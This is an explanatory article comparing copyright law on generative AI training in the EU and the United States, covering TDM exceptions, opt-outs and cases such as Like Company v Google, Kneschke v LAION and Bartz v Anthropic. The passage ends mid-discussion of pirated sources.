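# How copyright rules for generative AI differ between countries, and how developers comply with all of them

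## What is copied when a generative model is built, and whose law applies

To build a generative AI model, which produces text, images, music or code, a developer copies very large numbers of existing works. Many are under copyright, and countries disagree on when the developer may copy them without the owners' permission. In the European Union, the copying is generally lawful unless the owner has objected. American judges decide case by case under fair use. Japan has a broad exception for uses in which nobody reads or enjoys the work. South Korea has its own fair use clause, and in China a regulator checks that developers obtained their data lawfully. Large developers nonetheless tend to build one model and offer it in many countries.

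Which of these laws applies to a model depends on what the developer copied, at which stage, and where. "Training" covers several separate acts, often carried out by different companies on machines in different countries, and copyright lawyers usually assess each act separately.

### The right to make copies, and its limits

Of the exclusive rights that make up copyright, the most important for building a model is the reproduction right, which is the right to make or permit copies of a work. EU law defines it very widely. A 2001 directive, quoted in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), covers "temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form", of a whole work or a part. Maciej Szpunar is an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice, where he advises the judges but does not bind them. He delivered the opinion on 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v Google*, the first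 generative AI case to reach the court. Digital Policy Alert's technology regulation tracker lists the case as still under deliberation in its entry *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something and leaves facts and ideas free. In July 2023 a Hungarian news site belonging to Like Company reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton, and a user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarize the article. Anybody may repeat that Kozsó has this plan. The journalist's sentences, and the particular way of telling the story, are another matter. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Szpunar considers that an answer can infringe when it follows the article's telling so closely that a reader no longer needs the original.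 Gemini's summary also described a pool 25 metres long and the objections of critics. Neither was in the article, and an invented detail copies nothing. (Like Company sued under a separate EU right for press publishers and claims no copyright in the articles, but the freedom to repeat facts is common to both.)

This freedom is of limited help to a developer. A person can learn the facts in a newspaper without copying it, but a computer must copy a text, expression included, before it can analyze it. The reproduction right therefore applies even when the developer wants only the patterns in the language, and the developer needs either a licence or an exception, meaning a legal rule that allows copying without the owner's permission.

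Countries write their own exceptions, within a limit that most of them have accepted by treaty. The Berne Convention, the oldest of the main copyright treaties, contains a three-step test for exceptions to the reproduction right, and TRIPS, the intellectual-property agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), extends the test to the other exclusive rights. An exception must:

1. cover only certain special cases;
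2. not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work;
3. not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the author or other owner.

The second step is the hardest to apply to training. A newspaper normally exploits its archive by selling subscriptions, and a training run by itself does not take subscribers away. But some publishers now also license their archives to AI developers, and as more do so, it becomes easier to argue that an exception for training undercuts a real market. This argument is somewhat circular, because publishers can sell these licences only where no exception already makes them unnecessary. The third step allows some harm to owners, so an exception is easier to defend if it requires that they be paid or lets them object.

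Szpunar applied the three steps to the EU's exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text or data to find patterns, and concluded that training passes all of them. He also called the training questions hypothetical in this case and warned that some of his views on them are provisional. The test binds states, so another government could bring a WTO complaint against a country whose exception is too wide, but a publisher generally needs a national law to sue on. The EU, the United States, Japan, South Korea and China have all accepted the test and still have quite different rules, which suggests that it gives countries considerable freedom in writing their exceptions.

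### From web page to answer

Building a language model begins with collecting text. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, requests a page from the site's server and saves the file it receives. Whoever runs the crawler, often someone other than the model's developer, makes a copy by saving that file. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025), a policy brief from a project that Meta and Google supported, distinguishes the "upstream" organizations that scrape the web or compile datasets from the company that provides the model and from those that build products on it. A developer who downloads a ready-made dataset makes a new copy of every work in it. Developers may also obtain books in other ways, such as scanning printed copies or downloading files from a shadow library, a website that distributes pirated books or papers. All of these methods involve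 copying, but the method used can determine whether a copyright exception applies.

The developer then stores and cleans the collection. Software removes menus, advertisements and duplicates, and converts the text into tokens, the numbered fragments of words on which a language model operates. Each saved version is another copy. This includes the tokenized version, because anyone with the key can turn the numbers back into text, and the EU's definition covers copies in any form. An exception that allows these copies does not necessarily allow the developer to share them. Quintais points out that the EU's TDM exceptions let a developer copy protected works but not publish a dataset that contains them.

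During training, the developer loads the tokens in batches into the memory of many processors. At each position in a text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software compares this prediction with the token that follows and slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, so that the right token becomes more probable. The batches in memory are short-lived copies, and the EU's definition of reproduction includes temporary copies. The developer is the obvious party to hold responsible for them, even if a cloud company owns the processors. Szpunar concludes that using works for training involves acts of reproduction. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), a doctrinal study of the same case, says only that it may.

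After training, the developer copies the weights to the machines that will run the model, or publishes them for anyone to download. This copies an article, and so involves the reproduction right in it, only if the weights contain the article. In that case, everyone who downloads the weights also reproduces the article. Whether weights contain works from the training data is disputed, because models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training text (memorization).

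When a user asks a question, the model computes its answer token by token from the question and the weights. It does not consult the training collection, which may be on another continent or no longer exist. The answer reproduces a work only if it repeats protected expression from that work. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* adds that supplying answers through a public interface may also engage the right of communication to the public. If an answer contains a copy, it is debatable whether the company that runs the chatbot or the user who asked the question made it.

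Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they fetch current documents while answering a query. Software searches for relevant pages and places text from them alongside the user's question, and the model writes an answer from both. The chatbot's operator may therefore copy an article seconds before the answer appears, whether or not anyone trained a model on it. The article may have been published after the model's training ended.

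Szpunar's approach to *Like Company* depended largely on the difference between training and retrieval. He found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its models on the company's articles, but Gemini had presumably used them to answer users. In his view, the copies made in retrieval are sometimes legally relevant and sometimes freely permitted, depending on the circumstances. Eight months earlier, Guadamuz (2026), who followed the court's hearing, had complained in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* that Szpunar was using "training" and "RAG" (retrieval-augmented generation) interchangeably, but the written opinion deals with them in separate parts.

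### Whose law applies

Copyright is territorial, so a country's copyright law governs only acts done in that country. A novelist whose book is on sale in forty countries holds, in effect, forty national copyrights. Even the EU has no single European copyright, although directives have brought its member states' laws closer together.

When a copyright dispute crosses borders, the court applies the law of the country *for which* the owner claims protection. In the EU, this rule is in Article 8 of the Rome II Regulation, which covers liability outside contracts. Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention takes the same approach, according to *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, a post on the IPKat blog. That country need not be the one where the court sits, so a French judge can decide a claim under Japanese copyright.

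The rule lets the owner choose which national right to assert, but each right covers only what happens on its own territory. Guadamuz reports that Google relied on this limit at the hearing. Its lawyers accepted that Hungarian law applied, since Like Company claimed protection for Hungary, but argued that Hungarian law could not reach training done elsewhere. In *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence*, Milejska (2026) gives the example of a German owner who sues in Germany over a model that an American company trained entirely on American servers. She concludes that the court must apply US law because the copying took place in the United States. Under the exact wording of Article 8, however, US law applies when the owner claims protection for the United States, and a claim to German protection fails because nobody copied anything in Germany. Either way, fair use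 rather than the EU's TDM exception decides whether the American copying was lawful.

Jurisdiction, meaning which court may hear the case, is a separate question. A company based in the EU can be sued in its home country for all the damage it has caused, or in another member state for the damage done there. When an Austrian photographer, Pez Hejduk, sued in Austria over pictures on a German website, the Court of Justice held in 2015 that the Austrian court could hear the case because the site was accessible in Austria, but only for damage in Austria. For defendants from outside the EU, each member state generally applies its own rules on jurisdiction.

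The prevailing approach treats each act separately, but Szpunar questioned it at the hearing. He suggested that a court might have to look at the whole series of actions leading to an infringement, and cited *Acacia*, a dispute over car designs. Google's lawyers answered that reproduction and distribution are different rights and need separate analysis. Guadamuz agrees, because a court that merged the stages could treat any use of a model as an extension of its training, even if the output repeated nothing from the training data. *Acacia* is also an awkward precedent because an EU design, unlike copyright, is a single right for the whole Union. A related argument is that EU law should govern training abroad because training is an indispensable step towards a product on sale in Europe. Quintais rejects this because copying works to build a model and offering the finished model are distinct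 acts under distinct rules.

### One article in three countries

Suppose an Irish company runs a crawler on servers in Germany, and the crawler saves a copy of the dolphin article. The company sends its dataset to Japan and trains a model there. It then offers a chatbot in Hungary, where a user asks for a summary.

| Act | Country | What the company copies | Law that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Germany | The whole article, onto a server | German copyright law, with the EU's TDM exception |
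| Training | Japan | The dataset on arrival, then batches of it in memory | Japanese copyright law, with its exception for non-enjoyment use |
| Summary | Hungary | Any protected expression that the answer repeats | Hungarian copyright law |

The three results can differ. If the owner had validly opted out of TDM, the German copy may infringe while the training in Japan is lawful, and a summary that gives only the facts does not infringe in Hungary. A lawful act in one country does not excuse copying in another. An Irish court could in principle hear all three claims because Ireland is the company's home country, but it would have to apply a different country's law to each. If the chatbot fetched the article again through a server in Finland, Finnish law might also apply.

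Real cases are harder to map than this one. Websites often store copies of their pages on servers around the world to speed up delivery, so a crawler's operator may not know which country a page came from. Quintais doubts that a rule based on server location could work. In *Wintersteiger*, a 2012 case about jurisdiction, the Court of Justice refused to rely on a server whose location was uncertain. A model's answers raise a similar difficulty, since the machine that computes an answer may be in a different country from the person who reads it. For online material, European courts could ask whether people in a country can reach it (accessibility) or whether the operator aims it at them (targeting). The IPKat observes that the Court of Justice has tended to favour targeting, but that the Advocate General in a dispute over Anne Frank's writings appeared to prefer accessibility. An accessibility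 test would make it easier for owners to enforce their rights, possibly also against models from outside the EU.

### Copyright law and market-access rules

Because copyright law is territorial, developers can train a model where the copying is lawful and sell it everywhere else. A legislature that objects can do little through copyright law, but it can set conditions for the product. A market-access rule applies to a company because it offers a product in a market, wherever it made the product. Safety standards for toys and cars work this way.

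The EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' opt-outs. General-purpose models are those that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as large language models. How far this duty covers training outside the EU is in dispute. Quintais describes the Act as public law modelled on product safety rules, and copyright as private law that owners enforce themselves. An owner who wins a copyright case can obtain damages or a court order against the copying. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, or fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

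A developer can therefore defeat a copyright claim and still be penalized under the AI Act. In Milejska's example, the American company defeats the German owner's claim because its training was fair use in the United States, but the Commission may still fine it for ignoring European opt-outs. The owner would receive none of that money. The AI Act does not let private parties sue over the breach. They can only complain to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules.

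## The European Union: copying allowed unless the owner objects

The opt-outs that the AI Act protects come from Directive 2019/790 on copyright in the digital single market. Article 3 lets research bodies copy works for text and data mining (TDM), and owners cannot object. Article 4 lets anyone do so, including companies, unless the owner has opted out. Member states must write these exceptions into their own statutes, so a German court applies section 60d of the German Copyright Act in place of Article 3, and section 44b in place of Article 4.

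The EU adopted the directive more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Lawyers have since argued over whether training a generative model counts as TDM and what an owner has to do to object.

### What the two exceptions allow

Article 2(2) defines TDM as "any automated analytical technique" that examines digital text and data to produce information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations. Using a program to count how often newspapers mention inflation is plainly TDM.

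| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organizations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums | Anyone |
| Purpose | TDM for scientific research | TDM for any purpose |
| Lawful access | Required | Required |
| How long copies may be kept | As long as research requires, including later checks of the results, in secure storage | As long as TDM requires |
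| Can the owner opt out? | No | Yes |
| Can a contract forbid the mining? | No | Yes |

If a university and a software company subscribe to the same newspaper archive and the publisher then adds a valid opt-out, the university may keep mining the archive for its research, but the company must stop or buy a licence. A company cannot easily use the research exception in Article 3. To qualify, a research organization must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognizes. It does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results.

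The requirement of lawful access is fairly easy to meet. According to the directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, it covers access under a subscription or an open licence and access to anything freely available online, so an ordinary public web page qualifies. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Advocate General Szpunar would exclude plainly illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, and any copying that bypasses technical protection. According to the facts in LG München I (2026), a judgment of the Munich Regional Court, the American music generator Suno bypassed such protection when it extracted songs from YouTube, which uses a "rolling cipher" to hide the address of the audio file and prevent downloads. Suno trained its model in the United States, but on Szpunar's view a developer who did the same in Germany could not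 rely on Article 4.

The time limit on keeping copies is vaguer. Article 4 sets no period, and section 44b of the German Act adds only that users must delete the copies once they no longer need them for TDM. A company that trains a new model every few months can argue that it still needs its collection, and nothing obvious stops it from making that argument indefinitely. Neither article entitles the owner to payment.

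### Whether training is text and data mining

The argument for including training begins with the definition's wording, which covers "any" automated technique. Training is an automated analysis of text that produces numerical information about which tokens tend to follow which. The directive's purpose also supports this reading. Recital 18 mentions the development of new applications and technologies among the uses of TDM, and Article 4 exists so that companies, as well as universities, can mine. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, goes further and argues that training is not reproduction at all, because it encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. On that view, a developer needs Article 4 only as a fallback.

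The law professor Tim Dornis and the computer scientist Sebastian Stober made the best-known case against this reading in a 2024 study for Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance of creators' organizations. They argue that text and data mining extracts information about the content of works, while generative training also takes in the way authors arrange words, lines or sounds, which is what copyright protects. They add that legislators in 2019 were not thinking of systems whose output competes with the works they analyze.

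Much depends on how one describes what a model learns. A model trained on thousands of crime novels learns both that detectives question suspects and how crime writers build their sentences. Dornis and Stober argue that learning from the sentences uses protected expression. One counterargument is that a regularity found across thousands of novels is no single author's expression, and that the definition of TDM does not distinguish between kinds of information. This counterargument is weaker when a model has memorized a particular passage.

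The AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the wider reading considerable support. Article 53 of the Act, which requires developers to respect opt-outs, refers to Article 4(3) of the directive. That reference would be strange if Article 4 had nothing to do with building models. Recital 105 adds that developers may use TDM techniques extensively to retrieve and analyze content for training, and that they need permission to mine works whose owners have opted out. But the recital does not quite equate training with TDM, so it also fits a narrower view that Article 4 covers collecting and sorting the data but not the training itself. It is also debatable how far a 2024 recital can determine the meaning of a 2019 directive.

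The narrower view has some support in Germany. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a music collecting society sued over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. According to an editors' headnote to LG München I (2025), section 44b covers copies made while compiling the training material but not those made during training, because the latter do more than prepare for TDM. PwC's *LG München Urteil GEMA gegen Open AI* instead reports that the court placed language models within the scope of the TDM exceptions in principle, but refused the exception for the lyrics that remained in the model. That refusal would follow even if ordinary training were TDM, so the case supports the narrow view less strongly than the headnote suggests. The narrow view also has an odd practical result, since permission to assemble a collection is of little use to a developer that may not train on it.

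Italy's legislature took the opposite view in a law of September 2025, which permits TDM through AI models, "including generative AI", on the terms of the existing exceptions (quoted by the consumer organization Euroconsumers, 2026). But the Court of Justice, not a national parliament, decides what an EU directive means. In *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), a Hungarian court asked it whether the TDM exception covers training a language model.

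The Court assigned the case to its Grand Chamber, which hears its more important cases. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026), the society, a group of academics, urged the judges to be cautious. Szpunar was cautious in one respect in his opinion of 3 November 2026, advising the judges to declare the training questions inadmissible, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026). He cites the lack of evidence that Google trained on Like Company's articles. He also points out that the press publishers' right covers only the "online use" of press publications, which does not include training.

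Szpunar nevertheless answered the questions for completeness. In his view, Article 4 generally permits the use of protected works for training, provided that the developer has lawful access and respects opt-outs. He based this on the wording, context and purpose of the exception. His views on training outside the EU, on whether a trained model is itself a copy, and on chatbot answers raise separate questions. His answers are partly provisional, and he reserved the right to refine them in later cases. They do not bind the Court, which had not ruled by early December 2026.

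If the judges follow his advice on admissibility, they may decide the case without addressing training. A detailed opinion and most of the legal materials would then support the wider reading, but there would still be no binding ruling at EU level.

### *Kneschke v LAION*

The leading German case concerns an earlier stage, the preparation of a dataset. Robert Kneschke is a photographer who offers his pictures through a stock photo agency. LAION is a non-profit association that publishes free datasets for AI research. In the second half of 2021, LAION took the web addresses and captions of images from an American dataset and downloaded the images, including the agency's preview of one of Kneschke's photographs. Software compared each image with its caption and discarded poor matches. The finished dataset, LAION-5B, contains 5.85 billion pairs of links and descriptions but no images, according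 to the court press release in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). Kneschke sued over the copy LAION made when it downloaded his picture.

He lost at first instance in LG Hamburg (2024), where the judges relied on the research exception. On 10 December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal and held that both exceptions applied.

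LAION's status as a research body mattered because it removed any need to consider an opt-out. Kneschke argued that LAION was too close to the AI industry. Some of its members worked for companies such as Google and Stability AI, and it had received outside computing power and a $5,000 payment for data access. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted* explains that the appeal judges found none of this amounted to decisive influence over LAION. The judges regarded compiling and filtering the dataset as applied research in its own right, even though commercial developers could use the result.

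A research body can collect works that a company may not, but this helps companies get around the opt-out less than it seems, at least for a dataset of links. A company that wants to train on the pictures in LAION-5B has to download them itself. It has to rely on Article 4 for those copies, which means respecting opt-outs.

The judges held that comparing a picture with its caption is TDM under the general exception in section 44b, because it yields information about whether the two match. They rejected the argument that TDM must uncover something hidden in the data. Bird & Bird also read the judgment as confirming that the exception covers generative training, since the judges referred to Article 53 of the AI Act. But according to the press release, the judges considered it irrelevant whether later training would qualify. Their remarks on training were therefore unnecessary to the result,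 and the commentary's title overstates what the court had to decide.

The judges also applied the three-step test. They found that a dataset for internal analysis does not compete with the sale of photographs, and that possible competition from future AI models was too abstract a risk to count. They counted it against Kneschke that he had no valid opt-out, although the law had offered him one. This was somewhat harsh, because he had relied on the agency's website ban on "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

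Kneschke appealed again, to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. At the hearing on 3 September 2026, his lawyer argued that TDM means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION compared only one image and one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. The German statute supports LAION's argument because section 44b covers the analysis of "one or more" works, but the directive's definition lacks those words. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said the court must refer any open questions about the directive to the Court of Justice.

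*Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported six days later that the judges were poised to make such a reference. The headline of *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026) gives the date of the decision as 17 December 2026. A reference would considerably delay the final answer. The Hungarian questions in *Like Company* reached the Court of Justice in April 2025, and the opinion alone took nineteen months. Because LAION only prepared a dataset, the court could answer the German questions, too, without deciding whether training is TDM.

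### What counts as a valid opt-out

Under Article 4(3), an owner must reserve the right "expressly" and "in an appropriate manner". For content publicly available online, the article gives machine-readable means as an example. The German statute is stricter and requires machine-readable form for all works accessible online. Recital 18 of the directive also treats machine-readable means as the only appropriate ones for online content, but it counts a website's terms and conditions among them. Owners can therefore point to the mention of terms and conditions, and developers can reply that such terms count only if a machine can read them.

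Most people who object do so in an ordinary sentence, often deep in a website's terms. In *LAION Round 2* (2025), Paul Keller of the digital policy organization Open Future compares how courts in three countries have treated objections under Article 4(3).

| Court | Objection | Court's view |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court, September 2024 | Ban on bots in a photo agency's terms | Could count as machine-readable, because language models can process ordinary text |
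| Amsterdam District Court, October 2024 | News publishers' objection to automated reuse of their articles | No single technical standard, but automated systems must be able to detect and process the objection |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court, October 2025 | Ban on scraping or data mining in a policy on a public web page | Could be an appropriate objection |
| Hamburg Higher Regional Court, December 2025 | The same ban on bots as in 2024 | Not shown to be machine-readable in 2021 |

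The Danish approach is the easiest for owners, since it comes close to treating anything on the open web as machine-readable. The Amsterdam judges, in a case about a news aggregator, treated recital 18 as binding. They expected owners to object through metadata, tags or other technical means (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Neither case involved AI training.

On appeal in Hamburg, the judges said software must be able to capture the text of an objection and interpret it well enough to leave the work out automatically. The agency's ban did not mention TDM, so a program would have had to work out that a clause about bots covered it. The judges assessed this by the technology available when LAION downloaded the picture in 2021. Tools like ChatGPT, which Kneschke pointed out can read website terms, were not in wide use then.

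The result also depended on the burden of proof. A developer generally has to show that no opt-out exists, but if there is one, the owner has to show that it was machine-readable at the time. Kneschke argued that in 2021 somebody could easily have programmed a tool to detect such clauses, but he raised the point too late for the court to consider it. The judges did not decide whether developers must write their own software when standard tools fail. They accepted that a photographer may rely on an opt-out declared by an agency with a licence, even a non-exclusive one.

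The two Hamburg rulings had different outcomes, but both make an objection's validity depend on what software can understand. They differ mainly over which year's software to consider. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar takes a similar view and accepts robots.txt, a file of instructions a website gives to crawlers. He would also accept an objection in website terms if current crawlers can reliably understand it.

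Language models read so much better than they did in 2021 that a clear sentence against AI training has a far better chance of holding up in court today than the agency's ban had then. Keller doubts that a court would reach the same result on identical facts from 2025. It is still unclear whether "current crawlers" means the simple programs that companies actually run or the best ones they could run. If it means the programs they run, a developer could defeat plain-language objections by keeping its crawler simple. If it means the best ones possible, a developer might have to run a language model over the terms of every site it visits, which is possible but adds cost, and the model would still misread some clauses.

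### Whether the opt-out protects owners

One objection to the system is that opt-outs come too late. Germany's section 44b took effect in June 2021, and LAION downloaded its images in the second half of that year, when few photographers could have known that their pictures would be used to train image generators. Opting out today does not make that copying unlawful, and a developer cannot simply remove one picture from a finished model.

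Developers keep training new models, and each training run makes new copies, each of which needs its own exception. Because the Hamburg appeal judges assessed the opt-out at the time of use, an owner can argue that an objection declared after collection still applies to the next run. A developer would answer that it acquired its collection lawfully and may keep it for as long as text and data mining requires. The Hamburg judges did not have to settle this because the case was about a single download. Even if owners are right, a later opt-out protects them only against future models.

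Owners also usually cannot see whether developers respect their opt-outs. Kneschke could check because LAION publishes the web addresses of the images it used, but commercial developers usually keep their training data secret. Szpunar answers that the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A publisher can learn from such a summary that a developer crawled news sites, but the summary need not list individual works. The rule that a developer must prove the absence of an opt-out is more useful in court, but only after the owner has shown that the developer copied the work. In *Like Company*, for example, Szpunar would dismiss the training questions partly for lack of evidence that Google used the articles.

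Opt-outs are also harder to apply to works that circulate outside their owner's website. The law firm Garrigues gives the example of a small-scale creator whose work is shared by email or messaging services, where robots.txt is irrelevant. The firm fears that Article 4(3) will work for large rightsholders but not for others. Even large organizations can have this problem. GEMA, the collecting society in the Suno case, had declared an opt-out for its whole repertoire in the legal notice on its website, but Suno took the songs from YouTube. The Hamburg ruling helps when the site hosting a work has a licence and declares an opt-out, but it leaves open whether an author can rely on the opt-out of a site that has no licence.

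Defenders of Article 4 argue that opt-outs should also lead to licences, because an owner who can refuse can ask for money. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, disputes that publishers have this bargaining power. He counts 34 assumptions about markets in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source, and points out that no competition authority has found that publishers are able to bargain. If a small news site refuses, the developer may do without its work. The European Commission is considering whether to revise the rules.

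## The United States: fair use decided case by case

American copyright law has no specific exception for text and data mining, and an owner's opt-out has no formal effect on whether copying is lawful. A developer who copies works in the United States without a licence generally has to rely on fair use, a defence that judges developed in the nineteenth century and Congress wrote into section 107 of the Copyright Act in 1976. The section gives examples of purposes that can be fair, such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and lists four factors for the courts to weigh.

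### The four factors

Maynard, Reichman and colleagues (2025) set out the factors, which are in substance:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work.

Under the first factor, judges mostly look for a transformative use, meaning one with a new purpose or character. A parody of a song is usually transformative, unlike a photocopy made to avoid buying a book. In 2023 the Supreme Court tightened this test in a dispute over Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince. It held that a new style or message may not be enough when the copy serves much the same commercial purpose as the original. A developer can argue that training serves a new purpose because it uses novels to adjust a model's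 weights, whereas people read them for pleasure. A copyright owner can respond that the purpose is still similar because the developer adjusts the weights to sell a product that produces writing.

The second factor favours owners of creative works such as novels over owners of factual ones, but it rarely decides a case. The third can weigh against developers because training normally copies whole works, though courts have allowed people to copy whole works when the purpose required it. In 2015, a federal appeals court in New York held that it was fair use for Google to scan millions of complete books to build a search index that displayed only short snippets.

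The fourth factor covers lost sales of the work and lost income from adaptations and licences. It is the hardest to apply to training because a model can affect a market without repeating a sentence from any book.

Courts weigh the factors rather than simply counting them, and in practice the first and fourth usually matter most. At the June 2026 appeal hearing in *Thomson Reuters v Ross*, a judge asked what should happen if each side won two factors, according to LawNext's *At 3rd Circuit, Judges Press Ross and Thomson Reuters on Fair Use* (2026). Ritti and Whitford (2026) report in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges spent much of that hearing on whether Ross's use was transformative and whether its product replaced the original.

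Case-by-case rulings cannot give developers a general permission to train on copyrighted works. Fair use is a defence, so the developer has to prove it with evidence about particular works, copies and products. A trial court's judgment binds only the parties, and another trial judge may disagree with it. Even a federal appeals court's ruling binds only the federal courts in its own region.

Even the same court can reach different results within months. In April 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, found that UpCodes was probably making fair use of technical standards when it republished them word for word. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that UpCodes had a distinct purpose, telling people what the law is, and that the standards' owner had failed to prove harm to its market. In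 September the court ruled against Ross because the evidence of harm was stronger.

### Three disputes and their results

In *Bartz v Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from shadow libraries. Later it bought millions of printed books, scanned them and threw the paper away. It kept both collections as a permanent library and trained models on selections from them. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled on each use separately. According to *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (Sookman, 2025), he found that training was fair use. Scanning the purchased books was also fair because each scan replaced a paper copy, but keeping a library of pirated books was not.

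Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, decided *Kadrey v Meta*. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from shadow libraries. Chhabria ruled that the training was fair use on the evidence before him, but said that other authors could win.

*Thomson Reuters v Ross* concerns a different kind of system, a search engine for lawyers built by the start-up Ross Intelligence. A user typed in a legal question, and the program returned passages from a database of about ten million judicial opinions, which are free of copyright. Ross's contractors used headnotes to train it. Headnotes are short statements of the points of law in an opinion, written by editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service.

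According to the appeal opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the contractors wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions. They used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and labelled each passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The program therefore learned from both the editors' wording and their judgment about which passage answered which question.

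The district court compared the headnotes, memos and opinions one by one. For 2,243 headnotes, it found the memo's question so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. The Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026.

The table shows which side each factor favoured. The last column gives the district court's findings from February 2025.

| Factor | *Bartz*: copies for training | *Bartz*: pirated library | *Kadrey*: copies for training | *Ross*: headnotes |
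|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anthropic | Authors | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | Authors | Ross |
| Amount taken | Anthropic | Authors | Meta | Ross |
| Market effect | Anthropic | Authors | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Result | Fair | Not fair | Fair | Not fair |

The amount a developer copies evidently matters much less than what it builds with the copies. Ross copied less than Anthropic or Meta but still lost. Its lawyer told the appeal judges that it had copied only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, LawNext reports. That is about 22,400 headnotes, ten times the number on which the district court had ruled. Anthropic and Meta copied entire novels and won on the third factor, because the judges considered copying whole books reasonable for the purpose of training.

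The parties also disputed the preliminary question of whether Thomson Reuters owned any copyright in its headnotes, which often closely follow the court's own language. The Third Circuit held that choosing the point of law and the facts to include took enough creativity for copyright. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that an expression is unprotected when there are very few ways to state its idea. The objection has some force because there are only so many accurate ways to state a rule of law in a sentence or two, a difficulty that novelists and newspapers do not face.

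### Whether training has a new purpose

Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) quotes Alsup's finding that Anthropic's training was "exceedingly transformative". He compared the models to a reader who hopes to become a writer. IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic’s Training of LLMs with Authors’ Works ‘Quintessentially Transformative’* (2025) quotes his statement that they trained on books "to turn a hard corner and create something different". Chhabria disliked comparisons with human learning, but he also found the purpose of Llama's training highly transformative, because people read the authors' books for entertainment or education, while Llama can edit an email, translate a document or write code.

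The Third Circuit was much less sympathetic to Ross. The company argued that its users never saw a headnote, so the copying was only a step towards a product that contained none of Westlaw's text. The judges replied that this step served a legal research platform, which is also what Westlaw is. They called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

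Ross had relied on older software cases in which companies copied a rival's program to find out how it worked, then wrote compatible programs of their own. Courts held the intermediate copies fair. Judge Stephanos Bibas, who decided *Ross* in the district court, distinguished those cases partly because the copying had been needed to reach the unprotected ideas in the code. He concluded that Ross used the headnotes to save effort in building a rival to Westlaw (Sookman, 2025, *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross*). Ross already had the opinions and could have paid lawyers to write questions from them, but that would have been slower and more expensive.

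Developers of language models can argue more confidently that their copying was necessary, because nobody can extract the patterns of written English without copying a great deal of it, but it is harder for them to show that they needed any particular book.

The rulings can be reconciled if fair use depends on whether the finished product does the same job as the works used to train it. A general chatbot has thousands of uses, and replacing a given novel is at most a minor one. A model that a company trains on recipes in order to sell recipes looks much more like Ross's search engine, even if it is generative. News falls in between, since many people now get it from general chatbots.

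### Whether the source of the copies matters

The two California judges disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated downloading pirated books as a separate use that Anthropic had to justify. Anthropic could not justify it, because it kept the books even after deciding never to train on them again. Anthropic had cited the Google Books litigation, but Google began with books that libraries owned. "No authorized copies existed from which Anthropic made its first copies," Alsup wrote, as quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

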